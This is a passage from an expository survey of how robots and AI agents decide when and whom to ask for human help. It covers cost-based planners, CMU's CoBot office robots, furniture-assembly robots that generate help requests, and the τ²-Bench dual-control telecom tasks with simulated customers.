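| Doors, 9×9 grid | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 36 | 36 |
| Triangle Tireworld 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 32 | 27 |
| Triangle Tireworld 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 36 | 27 |
| Navigation, 3×103 grid | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 222 | 188 |
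| Navigation, 5×103 grid | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 232 | 209 |

With the penalty, the car in Triangle Tireworld 5 asks for an average of 4.6 tyres on each trip where it needs any. The 1.8 extra requests per trip save only 5 units of driving, or fewer than 3 units per request. In the smaller Navigation grid, 0.13 extra requests save 34 units, or about 260 per request, which is easier to justify. The penalty also cut planning time on the Doors grid from 805 seconds to 34.

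In Triangle Tireworld, the reported minimum probability of using help is 0.5 for every problem size. This is puzzling because the thesis says that a safe route with spare tyres always exists, and it proves that the minimum is zero whenever the robot has a proper policy of its own. Either the tested maps had no safe route or the planner missed it, and the thesis doesn't say which.

In a further test, Andrés Franch placed three imaginary people on each map, who each charged more to help farther from their own area. Policies planned with a price on every request never cost more than those planned with the penalty. In Triangle Tireworld, under the first person's charges, they cost 24.7, compared with 36.5 for the penalty. The Navigation results are less reliable. They are almost the same as the Doors results, and their totals of about 40 are far below the robot's own cost of around 200 on a similar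 grid, which suggests a copying error.

### Handing over control safely

The cost assigned to a request cannot capture everything that matters about it. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) discusses machines that work alone under some conditions but may need a person to finish a task, and divides them by whether their planning includes human help. A Roomba vacuum cleaner that gets trapped in a corner and waits is type I, because its plans do not include the person who might free it. A Roomba that texts its owner to ask to be moved to the second floor, and plans around the answer, would be type II. The planners in the thesis are also type II.

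Zilberstein uses "dead end" more narrowly, for a state from which the machine cannot reach its goal even with human help. A Mars rover that stops and waits for instructions is still in a "live" state, but a rover that has drained its battery and cannot recharge is in a dead end. A type II system is "strong" if it always stays safe while it waits, assuming people eventually respond, and "weak" otherwise. Under realistic conditions, a strong system has to cope with people who respond late or make mistakes. It might override a human action that would lead to a dead end, or act to give the person more time.

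The timing of a request also matters. Drivers who do not scan a curve about 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough, so a car that hands over control two seconds before a bend has asked too late, whatever the price of help. Zilberstein suggests that planners first ensure that the system stays in a live state and only then minimise the cost of reaching the goal.

The planners in the thesis do not model waiting, because human actions take effect immediately. In the delivery example, suppose that one request in ten goes unanswered until the robot's battery runs out. Route A would then fail on 4% of trips and route B on 1%. With a low help price, the planner would still choose route A unless the designer added a separate cost for failure.

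### Prices that depend on the situation

A fixed penalty for asking also ignores whether help would be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learns to estimate how well it would do alone and how well it would do with help, given the operator's expertise. It is meant to ask only when a person is likely to improve the outcome.

The cost of asking also rises when several agents share one helper. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models AI agents that each lack a piece of information and can either search old records for it or ask the same person. The model has separate costs for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. In one example, an agent asks at once when the interruption cost is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

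They also calculate a "price of shared attention", which is the extra cost when two tasks need the same person. If each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that used these prices cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes the person's answers are always correct.

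Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. In one of their examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the agent has such work. A planner that minimised requests would not ask early, even where the time saved was worth more than the interruption.

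### Who bears the cost

The help price is a number inside the planner. Waymo pays people to close doors, but nobody receives the penalty D in the thesis, and the helper doesn't know its value. This number still determines how often the agent asks for help. If the designer of the delivery robot sets it at 20 instead of 30, the robot switches from route B to route A, and the people along the way get 40 requests per 100 trips instead of 10.

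Switching from route B to route A saves the operator 8 units per trip. If each request really costs a helper 50 units, the 0.3 extra requests per trip cost helpers 15. The planner calculates a total cost of 10 for route A and 12 for route B, but the true totals are then 22 for route A and 15 for route B.

The planner assumes people always agree, so refusals would not correct the cost it assigns to a request. If people refuse half the time and the robot keeps asking until someone agrees, each favour takes two requests on average. Route B then has the lower expected cost once each request costs more than about 13.3, but a planner that ignores refusals keeps choosing route A up to 26.7. Designers could adjust for this by measuring how often people agree to help, as researchers have done with office robots. They would still need to find out what each request costs the helper, or make the operator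 pay for it.

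## Office robots that ask people to press the lift button

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots are wheeled robots that guide visitors and carry messages and objects around an office building. They have no arms, so they cannot open a door, pick up a cup or press a lift button. They also sometimes get lost, because they estimate their position from the strength of WiFi signals. People who work in the building could solve either problem in seconds, and from 2010 the robots' designers studied when the robots should ask for help, and whom.

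### Help in return for a service

In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) proposed a "symbiotic" relationship in which the robot does tasks for people, they help it in return, and neither side directs the other. A robot has symbiotic autonomy if it asks for help with its known limits as part of this relationship.

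In their test case, CoBot accompanies someone visiting the building for a day of meetings. The visitor can read a door label but doesn't know the way, while CoBot has a map but may not be able to locate itself on it. CoBot leads the visitor from room to room, points out laboratories on the way and fetches drinks. To fetch coffee, it asks a person near the coffee maker to load the cup, so the helper may be someone other than the visitor.

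CoBot asks for help when its estimated chance of completing an action alone falls below a threshold. For opening a door the chance is zero, so it always asks. For driving, the chance depends on how well the robot can locate itself. The researchers also proposed penalizing the robot for things the visitor would dislike, such as arriving late or having to answer a question, but they left these penalties out of their navigation experiment.

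### How often a lost robot should ask

CoBot represents its position as a set of guesses. The guesses signal trouble when they spread over more than 2 metres, or when some imply that it should turn next and others that it should drive on. Rosenthal and colleagues compared four rules for when CoBot should ask for help, using a schedule of 12 meetings that required about 818 metres of driving on one floor. When CoBot asked, a person clicked its location on a map, and CoBot restarted its guesses around that point.

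| When CoBot asks | Questions | Driving (s) | Waiting for answers (s) | Sum (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,666 | 0 | 1,666 |
| Guesses spread too far | 25 | 1,523 | 200 | 1,723 |
| Guesses conflict | 38 | 1,495 | 304 | 1,799 |
| Either | 62 | 1,511 | 496 | 2,007 |
| Both | 8 | 1,547 | 64 | 1,611 |

All four rules shortened the driving by 7% to 10%, mostly because CoBot overshot fewer rooms and junctions. But three of them made the whole trip longer, because the robot spent more time waiting for answers than it saved on driving. Only the strictest rule shortened the trip, from 1,692 seconds without help to 1,653, including stops to replan. Under that rule, CoBot never asked a question in a corridor, where a robot unsure of its position can just keep driving.

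The 39-second advantage depends on how quickly people answer. The waiting times come to exactly 8 seconds per question under every rule, so they look more like a fixed allowance than measured response times. If each answer took 13 seconds, the strictest rule would save no time.

The researchers then invited five people who had never been in the building to attend four meetings with CoBot. Four thought it asked too many questions, and one thought the number was about right. Four said they would use it again. The other gave the lowest possible rating for the number of questions and said he would reconsider if it asked fewer. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their ratings fit the exchange the researchers had in mind, since each visitor both answered the questions and received the service.

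### Learning who answers

A visitor walks beside CoBot all day, but when the robot travels alone, it has to rely on people in their offices, who may be out, busy or wrong. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) modelled these helpers using the two probabilities introduced earlier, availability (α) and accuracy (η). In their model, each person has their own α and η and a known office, and the robot can ask them only from outside that office.

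A request also has a cost λ, which may differ between people, but the robot incurs it only if the person answers. The researchers assume that an unanswered request doesn't bother anyone, so there is no penalty for trying people who rarely reply. The assumption is doubtful, because someone who looks up and decides to ignore the robot has still lost their concentration.

Designers will rarely know α and η in advance, so the robot learns them on the job. The difficulty is that it asks because it is lost, and a lost robot can't be sure whose office it is outside. It therefore divides the credit or blame among all the possible offices. If b(s) is the probability that the robot is outside office s and t is the number of the current run, then after a request with no reply

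α(s) becomes (1 − b(s)/t) × α(s)

After a reply, the robot makes the same reduction and then adds b(s)/t. Suppose that on run 10 the robot is 75% sure it is outside Ann's office and 25% sure it is outside Ben's, and that Ann and Ben each have an estimated availability of 0.6. If nobody answers, Ann's estimate falls to 0.555 and Ben's to 0.585, even though the robot asked only one of them. The researchers acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimates may never settle on the true values.

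The accuracy estimate has a similar flaw. The robot counts an answer as correct to the extent that it matches what the robot already believed. If the robot is confident that it is outside Ann's office but is really outside Ben's, and Ben says so, the robot lowers its estimate of Ann's accuracy.

The method nevertheless worked in a small simulation with two helpers who always answered correctly. After 5,000 runs, the robot estimated their availability at 67% and 41%; the true values were 70% and 40%. It recalculated its plan only when a statistical test showed that an estimate had changed significantly, which saves a lot of computing. The simulation tests the learning method but not whether fixed probabilities describe how real office workers behave.

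In the same simulation, the robot can expect to do better by heading for the office of the person who is less likely to answer. It reaches the office it intends 75% of the time, then chooses between two moves. Depending on which office it has reached, one move is worth 10 and the other −10. Receiving an answer subtracts 1. The robot can expect a total of 5 without asking, about 6.4 if it heads for the person who answers 70% of the time and asks on arrival, and about 8.0 if it heads for the person who answers only 40% of the time and asks. In the last case, if nobody replies, the robot can infer that it is probably at the intended office, because the person there seldom replies.

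### Waiting at the lift or fetching someone

CoBot can ask anyone whose office it is passing about its location, but it needs someone at the lift to help it change floors. The helper has to press the call button, hold the doors, press the floor number inside and hold the doors again on arrival, which means riding along.

Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, first surveyed 50 people about when a robot's requests for help would be acceptable, using 100 questions and maps of the building. When one person was in a nearby office and another might be at the lift, participants said 60% of the time that a robot needing the lift should look there first, where anyone already waiting would be about to press the button anyway. For making coffee, they favoured checking the help location first 80% of the time. Most respondents would walk up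 to 15 metres to help, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building.

Respondents' willingness to help also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had asked. If nobody else had been at the lift, 69% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours. Only 47% said so if they had arrived to find someone already there, which made their walk unnecessary. The survey described imagined situations, so respondents did not actually have to help.

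The algorithm that the researchers built on these answers works as follows:

1. CoBot drives to the lift, asks anyone there for help, and waits up to a set time.
2. If nobody agrees, it calculates an expected cost for each office and drives to the cheapest.
3. If the person there agrees, they go to the lift together, and CoBot updates its record of that helper.
4. If the person refuses or doesn't answer, CoBot crosses the office off and recalculates. It stops when it has had help or has no offices left.

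The expected cost of an office is

T + α{A + w[R + uU + (1 − e)(X + F)] + (1 − w)F} + (1 − α)F

T is the cost of the robot's drive to the office, A the cost of asking, and R the cost of the helper's walk to the lift. The helper is in with probability α, agrees with probability w, and manages the task with probability e. U is the cost to a helper who turns out to be unnecessary, which happens with probability u, and X is the cost of a failed attempt. F is the cost of having to try elsewhere. In the exact version, F is the cost of the best remaining plan, but there are too many possible plans to calculate this, so CoBot uses a constant. The constant only has to exceed the cost of a successful request at any office.

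The constant F can determine whom the robot disturbs. Suppose two people are in their offices and both know how to use the lift. The nearer one agrees 40% of the time, and T and R are both 10. The farther one agrees 90% of the time, and T and R are both 30. Let A be 5 and uU be 2 for each person. The expected costs are 19.8 + 0.6F for the nearer person and 63.8 + 0.1F for the farther one. The robot goes to the nearer person if F is 70 and to the farther one if F is 100. Both values of F meet the researchers' condition.

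The formula includes the helper's walk to the lift but not the ride to another floor or the journey back. These are no extra trouble for someone who was already taking the lift, but they may be the largest part of the favour for someone fetched from a desk.

### How long to wait

Rosenthal and Veloso first tried to set the waiting time by treating arrivals at the lift as random and independent. With that model, the robot never left the lift to fetch someone. Let m be the average time until someone arrives and g the time it takes to fetch someone. If the robot waits for a limited time and someone arrives in that time with probability p, its average total time is mp + g(1 − p). This is (m − g)p longer than fetching someone at once, but it spares an office worker an interruption on a fraction p of trips. Each spared interruption therefore adds an average of m − g to the robot's time, however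 long the robot waits. If sparing someone justifies that delay in the first minute of waiting, it also does in every later minute, so the robot keeps waiting.

The researchers instead borrowed a rule from the "ski rental" problem, in which a person must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how often they will ski. The robot waits about as long as it would take to fetch someone, then goes. This takes at most about twice as long as going at once.

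A simulation of 28 offices compared this rule with two simpler ones. People came to the lift every 5 minutes on average on one floor and every 10 minutes on another, figures taken from the real building. A robot that only waited at the lift took about that long to get help. One that went straight to the offices almost always got help in under 3 minutes, but it interrupted somebody every time. The combined rule took a time between the two, and it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one. If fetching help takes 3 minutes, each interruption avoided adds 2 minutes of delay on the busier floor and 7 on the quieter one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily interruptions are weighted against delay.

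The trials with the real robot were less informative. When CoBot only waited, it completed 66 tasks that involved changing floors, and someone came after an average of one minute. People were curious about the robot and sometimes followed it around. By the time the researchers tried the combined rule, the novelty had worn off. CoBot then waited at the lift for an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for help. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the 5 to 10 minutes expected from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds do not include the search. They do not report how long it took to get help, or how many people refused.

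CoBot could choose an office sensibly because sensors in the building showed which offices were occupied. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (Stuede, Lerche and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot without such sensors. It learned from two days of its own observations how often people appeared in each square metre of a university floor, then compared plans that combined waiting in some places with searching along routes between them. Outside a little-used storage room, the best plan was to drive to the building's entrance, wait there, and then move on past the lifts to a seating area. The robot found a person in 98.8% of runs with this plan, compared with 62.8% when it drove to the busiest spot and stayed there. Outside the cafeteria, waiting first cut the average time from 63 seconds to 36.

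In 94% of 198 runs, the method found someone, meaning that a person was in front of the robot for at least 3 seconds. The robot did not ask any of these people for help.

### Predicting who will agree

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, studied what happens after the robot has found someone. They argue that a single availability figure mixes up two factors, because some people are more helpful than others and anyone is less helpful when busy.

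The study's 140 participants played an online game as an IT administrator who walks between offices fixing computers, usually against a time limit. A delivery robot sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room. The researchers varied the time pressure and the share of encounters in which the robot asked for help. Participants helped correctly with 29.3% of the 1,260 requests, clicked "can't help" for 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. The rest were mistakes, such as agreeing to help and then leaving the robot behind.

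The researchers fitted a model in which the probability of helping is 1/(1 + e^−f), where

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here b is busyness, the minimum time needed for the person's own task divided by the time available, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. The individual's helpfulness is h, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The table shows the formula's predictions when the robot has asked in two of the last five encounters.

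| Person | No time limit | Just enough time to help as well (b = 1/7) | Barely enough time for own task (b = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less helpful | 8% | 2% | under 1% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| One standard deviation more helpful | 92% | 74% | 32% |

Because ρ appears only in a product with b, frequent requests put people off only when they are busy. Participants' comments suggest what h might contain. One participant felt sorry for the robot as a new colleague, and another thought that only the staff responsible for the robot should have to help it.

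In a second experiment with 100 people, the researchers compared robots that planned with the full model, with busyness and frequency only, or with individual differences only. The individual-differences model resembles the 2011 CoBot model. At each encounter, the robot could ask for help or guess one of 31 rooms. It scored 1 for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 for each request. Robots using the full model scored an average of 2.74, compared with 1.87 and 1.80 for the others. They made 7.8 requests on average, and people agreed to about half of them. Robots using the other two models made around 10 each, and people agreed to about a third.

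The comparison is less damaging to the 2012 CoBot planner, which already considers whether people are busy and how often it has asked them. Nanavati and colleagues add a way to learn from people's behaviour, rather than survey answers, how much each factor matters. However, their participants were playing a game and lost only points by helping. The researchers expect the same factors to matter in a real office but say the numbers may differ.

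### When help doesn't improve anything

A person who is willing to help can still fail. CoBot's formula includes e, the probability that the helper succeeds, but e depends only on the helper. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* also takes the robot's situation into account, because the same operator may free a robot from one dead-end tunnel but waste its time in another.

The researchers trained their system on records of 134 simulated exploration runs. The robot earned points for a request if an operator intervened and the robot then explored more ground, and it lost points if the intervention achieved nothing. Because the robot might have made the same progress without help, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it. They found that the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

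Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors for three 10-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. Without alerts, the robot explored 569 square metres. With alerts triggered by fixed rules, such as one that applied when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds, it explored 596. The learned system raised this to 678 while cutting alerts from 17 to about 11 per session. The share of alerts that led to an intervention followed by progress rose from 47% to 63%. Participants rated their workload lowest with the learned system, but their trust in the robot did not change significantly.

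More than a third of the learned alerts still achieved nothing by that measure. The scoring also has no separate term for the operator's time, so it penalizes an interruption only when it fails to produce progress or proves unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a supervisor whose job is to watch the robot, but it would be a poor rule for a colleague at a desk, whose own work is disrupted even by useful alerts.

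### From colleagues to strangers

A supervisor has a duty to help, and a colleague at least expects to meet the robot again. It is harder to predict who will help among people with less connection to the robot. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) studied this in *Help, Anyone?*, a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants built Lego models and used a robot to send each other bricks. Most of the pairs were strangers. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot and made it get lost, stop in the wrong place or get stuck. The robot then asked to be pushed.

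The 38 participants met all 112 requests. The person who had given the robot its last command helped 90% of the time, and the person closer to it helped 79% of the time. These figures overlap because they often describe the same person. The researchers suggest that whoever sent the robot feels responsible for it, and propose that a robot should ask that person first and then the nearest person.

The perfect success rate needs qualification because participants were paid and could not finish their models without the robot. One pair ignored several requests until the experimenter came back and told them to follow the robot's instructions. People also became annoyed as the requests went on, particularly when the robot needed rescuing on its final trip.

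Pedestrians have none of these reasons to help. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, the paper on the playful street robot described earlier, Yu et al. (2024) see the main difficulty as persuading people to give up time and accept a disruption. In two earlier studies cited by Nanavati and colleagues, 44% of people surveyed and 37% of office workers noticed a robot seeking help but did not interact with it. Nanavati and colleagues also cite findings that people are more likely to help if the favour is small, if the robot offers something they want or if it is already doing a task for them. People are less likely to help when they are busy or have seen the robot fail, and the wording of the request also affects whether they help.

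Passers-by also have to understand that the robot is stuck and needs their help. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), 17 people in four focus groups acted out encounters between stuck robots and pedestrians, playing both roles. They came up with ways for a robot to ask without words, such as turning towards a person, showing where it is trying to go, or displaying an emotion. The paper's advice to designers includes offering suitable incentives. Role-play is useful for generating ideas, but it gives little evidence of how many people would stop on a real street.

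### Who pays for the deliveries

The objection that requests can save the operator effort by burdening the helper also applies to CoBot. The person who ordered the delivery benefits, while somebody on the same corridor leaves their desk to ride in a lift without being paid for it. Rosenthal and colleagues' idea of symbiosis offers a reply, since the robot also does things for the people it asks. Rosenthal and Veloso add that their planner tries the lift first and considers how recently and how often each person has helped, which should stop it from pestering anyone.

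The first reply is convincing for the visitor companion but less so for the lift. CoBot records where each helper sits, how likely they are to agree and when they last helped, but not what it has done for them. Someone who never orders a delivery can press buttons for years and get nothing back, and the planner will not take this into account. Keeping count would be easy and might make people more willing to help, given the finding that they prefer to help robots that are doing something for them.

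Spreading requests across people conflicts with asking those the robot has learned are more willing to help. In Nanavati and colleagues' experiment, a request carried a penalty of 0.2 and a guess had a 1 in 31 chance of being right. Ignoring what the robot might learn by asking, it gains from a request whenever the chance of help is above about 21%. By the figures in the table, the robot would never ask the less helpful person, even when that person had nothing else to do, but it would ask the more helpful one even when they had barely enough time for their own work.

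Nanavati and colleagues point out that this could burden women most, because research has found that women tend to be more altruistic than men, or that people expect them to be. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly, as CoBot's planner in effect does. The robot would then more often approach people who refuse, and whoever ordered the delivery would wait longer.

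## Telling a person what to do: furniture robots and telephone support agents

A person who agrees to help can still do the wrong thing if the request is vague. If a robot only needs someone to press a lift button, its designers can write the request in advance. A robot that might need any of several similar parts has to compose its request on the spot. A telephone support agent may have to talk a customer through a dozen steps on a device it cannot see.

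### From a failed step to a request

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues programmed a team of small mobile robots to assemble an IKEA table. The plan had 48 steps and took about ten minutes when nothing went wrong, but in the experiments something failed roughly every two minutes. For example, a robot might drop a table leg or need one that was out of reach.

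As in the delivery robot's plan, each step has preconditions and expected effects. A motion-capture system tracks every part, robot and person in the room, so the software can check these conditions before and after each step. If a robot has tried to pick up a leg but isn't holding it, the software pauses the assembly and does the following:

1. It works out what a person could do to make the failed condition true, using a model of possible human actions that the designers supplied.
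2. It chooses a sentence that describes this action, and the robot says it aloud.
3. It keeps checking the condition for up to 60 seconds.
4. If the condition becomes true, the robots carry on. Otherwise they move to another part of the assembly.

The helper never has to report back, because the tracking system shows whether the leg is in the gripper. The robots involve a person only after a step has failed, whereas the São Paulo planners can include a human action in the plan from the start.

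### Choosing the sentence

Tellex and colleagues reused a program for understanding commands, called the Generalized Grounding Graph, to choose the robot's words. Given a sentence, the program estimates how well each phrase fits the objects, places and actions around the robot. Inverse semantics reverses this process, starting from the action the robot needs and searching for words that will produce it. The program's training data included 326 requests from online workers, who watched videos of people assembling furniture and wrote how they would ask for each action.

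A small grammar generates candidate sentences, and the robot scores each one. The researchers compared two scores. The simpler one, S1, measures only how well the sentence fits the wanted action, by multiplying together the probabilities that each phrase fits what it describes. The other, S2, estimates the probability that a listener will arrive at the wanted action:

S2(Λ) = Σ p(Φ | Γ, Λ, M) / Σ p(Φ | Γ′, Λ, M)

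Here Λ is the sentence and M is the robot's model of its surroundings. An interpretation Γ matches each phrase to a particular thing or action, and Φ means that all these matches are correct. The numerator sums over only the interpretations with the desired action, while the denominator sums over every interpretation Γ′.

Suppose a robot needs a white leg that is on a black table. Another white leg and a black leg are on the floor. For illustration, let a phrase fit a leg with probability 0.9 if it describes the leg correctly and 0.1 if it doesn't. The words "hand me" fit every leg equally well, so the table of probabilities omits them.

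| Request | Fit to the wanted leg (S1) | Fit to the other white leg | Fit to the black leg | Chance of getting the right leg (S2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand me the leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 33% |
| "Hand me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 47% |
| "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 89% |

S1 ranks the clearest request last because each extra phrase multiplies the score by at most 1, but S2 ranks it first because the extra phrase makes the request a poor fit for the other legs.

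Calculating S2 is slow because the robot has to consider every way a listener could interpret a sentence. The robot therefore calculates S2 only for a shortlist of the sentences with the best S1 scores. This shortcut works against the purpose of S2. In the example, a shortlist of two would leave out the only clear request.

S2 also treats every interpretation as equally likely before the robot speaks. A person who has just watched the robot reach for the black table and miss would probably understand "hand me the leg." The estimate suits a helper who hasn't been watching, which is the kind the researchers had in mind.

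### What people did with the requests

Tellex and colleagues first tested the sentences online and reported the results in the draft they submitted for review. Workers saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the requested action.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Best S1 score | 52.3% |
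| Best S2 score | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94.0% |

"Help me" did no better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The improvement with S2 was statistically significant, so modelling the listener helped, but S2 still left room for improvement compared with sentences written by people. Many workers confused "near the black table" with "under the black table", and the grammar had no phrase such as "next to", which might have prevented this.

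In the experiment with real robots, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. The robots said only "Please help me" to half of them and used S2 for the others.

| Measure | "Please help me" | S2 request | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions without a mistake | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Interventions that succeeded within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
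| Time per intervention, excluding hand-offs | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

Only the difference in mistakes is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The vague request worked far better here than online, probably because people in the room could look at the robots and try several things before time ran out. They had also received a list of actions that might help. A precise request mainly kept people from trying the wrong thing first.

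The robots in the control group gave no details, so the experiment shows that a specific request is better than a vague one. It doesn't show that a robot needs a listener model to be specific, because a template might have done nearly as well. Only the online test compares templates with the listener model.

Some requests were also hard to carry out however they were worded, so the robot's choice of action matters too. About half of the robots' 102 requests were for someone to put a part directly into a gripper, which people found hard even after practice. The researchers suggest that the robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the floor nearby. Some participants answered the robots with questions, but the robots couldn't reply. Experimenters also had to step in 34 times, about once every seven minutes, to protect the hardware or get the software out of an endless loop, which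 is too often to count this as a working system.

More recently, *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) studies differences between listeners by keeping the robot's request the same and varying how much people know about the scene or the robot's interface. The S2 score is calculated as if everyone interprets a sentence the same way, so a robot using it would choose the same words for a technician and a visitor.

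### A phone that the agent cannot touch

A support agent can talk to the customer but can't see the customer's phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation. In an earlier test, τ-bench, customers of a shop or an airline could only talk, and the agent made all the changes. In the new test's telecom tasks, the customer's phone has a fault, and the agent usually needs the customer to change some of the phone's settings.

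This is dual control, where the agent and the person can both change the same environment, but with different tools. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing company records, such as one that enables roaming on a customer's line. The customer has 30 tools for checking and changing the phone, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off.

Barres and colleagues describe the setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. This differs from the decision process that Andrés Franch used to price help in two ways: there are two decision-makers, and neither sees the whole state. It works as follows:

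- The state consists of the company's records, the condition of the phone, and a log of everything that either side has done or written.
- On each turn, only one side acts. It either uses a tool or sends a message.
- Whoever uses a tool sees the result. The other side learns about it only from a message.
- Both sides share one reward, which depends on the state. In the telecom tasks, the agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

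Suppose a customer writes that mobile data has stopped working. The agent looks up the account, finds nothing wrong, and asks whether airplane mode is on. The customer checks and says it is. The agent asks them to turn it off, and they do. The agent has asked the customer first for an observation and then for an action.

The order matters because the customer's tool toggles airplane mode. If the agent told the customer to use it without asking the question first, the customer could turn airplane mode on and add a second fault. The São Paulo planners have a similar rule that a robot must know a fact is false before it asks a person to make it true.

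Faults can also hide one another. Picture messages may fail because mobile data is off, and mobile data may fail because the phone has no service. The researchers wrote 15 groups of small faults, each with a way to cause it, a way to fix it and a check that the fix worked. They combined these into 2,285 tasks and used 114. Software confirmed that the known solution to each task worked and that the problem remained until every step was done. On average, restoring phone service required 2.3 actions, fixing mobile data 4.3 and fixing picture messages 6.0. The longest solution took 12.

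The customer is also a language model. In the original experiments it was GPT-4.1, given written instructions and sometimes a personality. Simulating the customer cost about 6 cents per task, far less than paying a person to play the part.

### The same tasks with and without a customer

The researchers also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and had all the tools, including those the customer normally has. Each solo score in the table is the score with a customer plus the drop that the paper reports.

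| Model | With a customer | Alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | 67% | 25 points |

An agent working without a customer cannot fail because of poor communication. GPT-4.1 failed 48% of the time alone and 66% of the time with a customer. If it would have failed those 48% either way, reasoning errors explain nearly three-quarters of its failures with a customer. o4-mini failed 33% of the time alone and 58% with a customer, so the same calculation gives 57%. By these figures, reasoning caused more of the failures than communication and coordination, which Barres and colleagues call the critical bottleneck. Their comparison does show that adding a customer makes the tasks much harder.

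The two modes also differ in more than communication. The solo agent's written summary states what counts as success, while an agent with a customer has to ask what is wrong. The simulated customer makes mistakes too. In a manual check of 50 telecom conversations, annotators found three in which the customer's error made the task impossible, although the caption of the paper's table says there were none. If that 6% is typical, such errors could account for up to a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop.

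Another test instead removed most of the reasoning by giving the agent the correct list of steps, so that it only had to get the customer to carry out their share. Both models did better than when they had to work out the steps, and o4-mini improved more. Adding a detailed troubleshooting guide to the list made both models do worse, perhaps because the extra instructions were confusing, though the same guide helped slightly when they had no list.

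Tasks that needed more than seven actions almost never succeeded with a customer. The number of steps alone may not explain this, because eight steps that each independently had a 90% chance of going right would still all succeed 43% of the time. Long tasks probably also have harder steps, since they involve several faults at once. The advantage of working alone shrank on these tasks, from 30 or 40 points to under 20.

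The customer's personality also made a difference. Agents did better when the customer was a patient office administrator of 41 than when the customer was an anxious retired librarian of 64 who found step-by-step instructions confusing. But customers with no stated personality were as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, so it is difficult to use the librarian to measure how much trouble an agent would have with a real person who dislikes technology.

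### Almost perfect scores

By 2026, the best agents solved nearly every telecom task. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which is less reliable because it compiles scores from elsewhere, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The summary of *τ²-Bench* for the 2026 ICML conference still lists the best current assistants at only 34% to 49%, but those scores are for models from early 2025.

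A model that solves 99.1% of the tasks with a customer could gain at most 0.9 points by working alone. So the gap of around 20 points has nearly disappeared for the leading models, at least on these tasks and with this kind of customer.

Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the test. If the customer's mistakes made 6% of tasks impossible, no agent could score above about 94%. Either the sample of 50 conversations overstated that rate, or newer tests use a better customer or better tasks. Sierra has since released a successor, τ³-bench, which corrects existing tasks.

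*UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that developers have also begun to train agents on conversations with simulated users. An agent trained this way may learn habits that work better on simulated customers than on people. The leading scores don't show whether this has happened.

The successor also includes spoken conversations, which are closer to a real support call. *τ-Voice* (2026) lists difficulties that speech adds, including background noise, unfamiliar accents, interruptions and the loss of sound quality on a phone line. An agent that could give good instructions may still fail to find a customer's account because it misheard their name at the start.

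### Where simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The largest difference, 14 points, is close to the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost in the telecom tasks when it had to work with a customer instead of acting alone.

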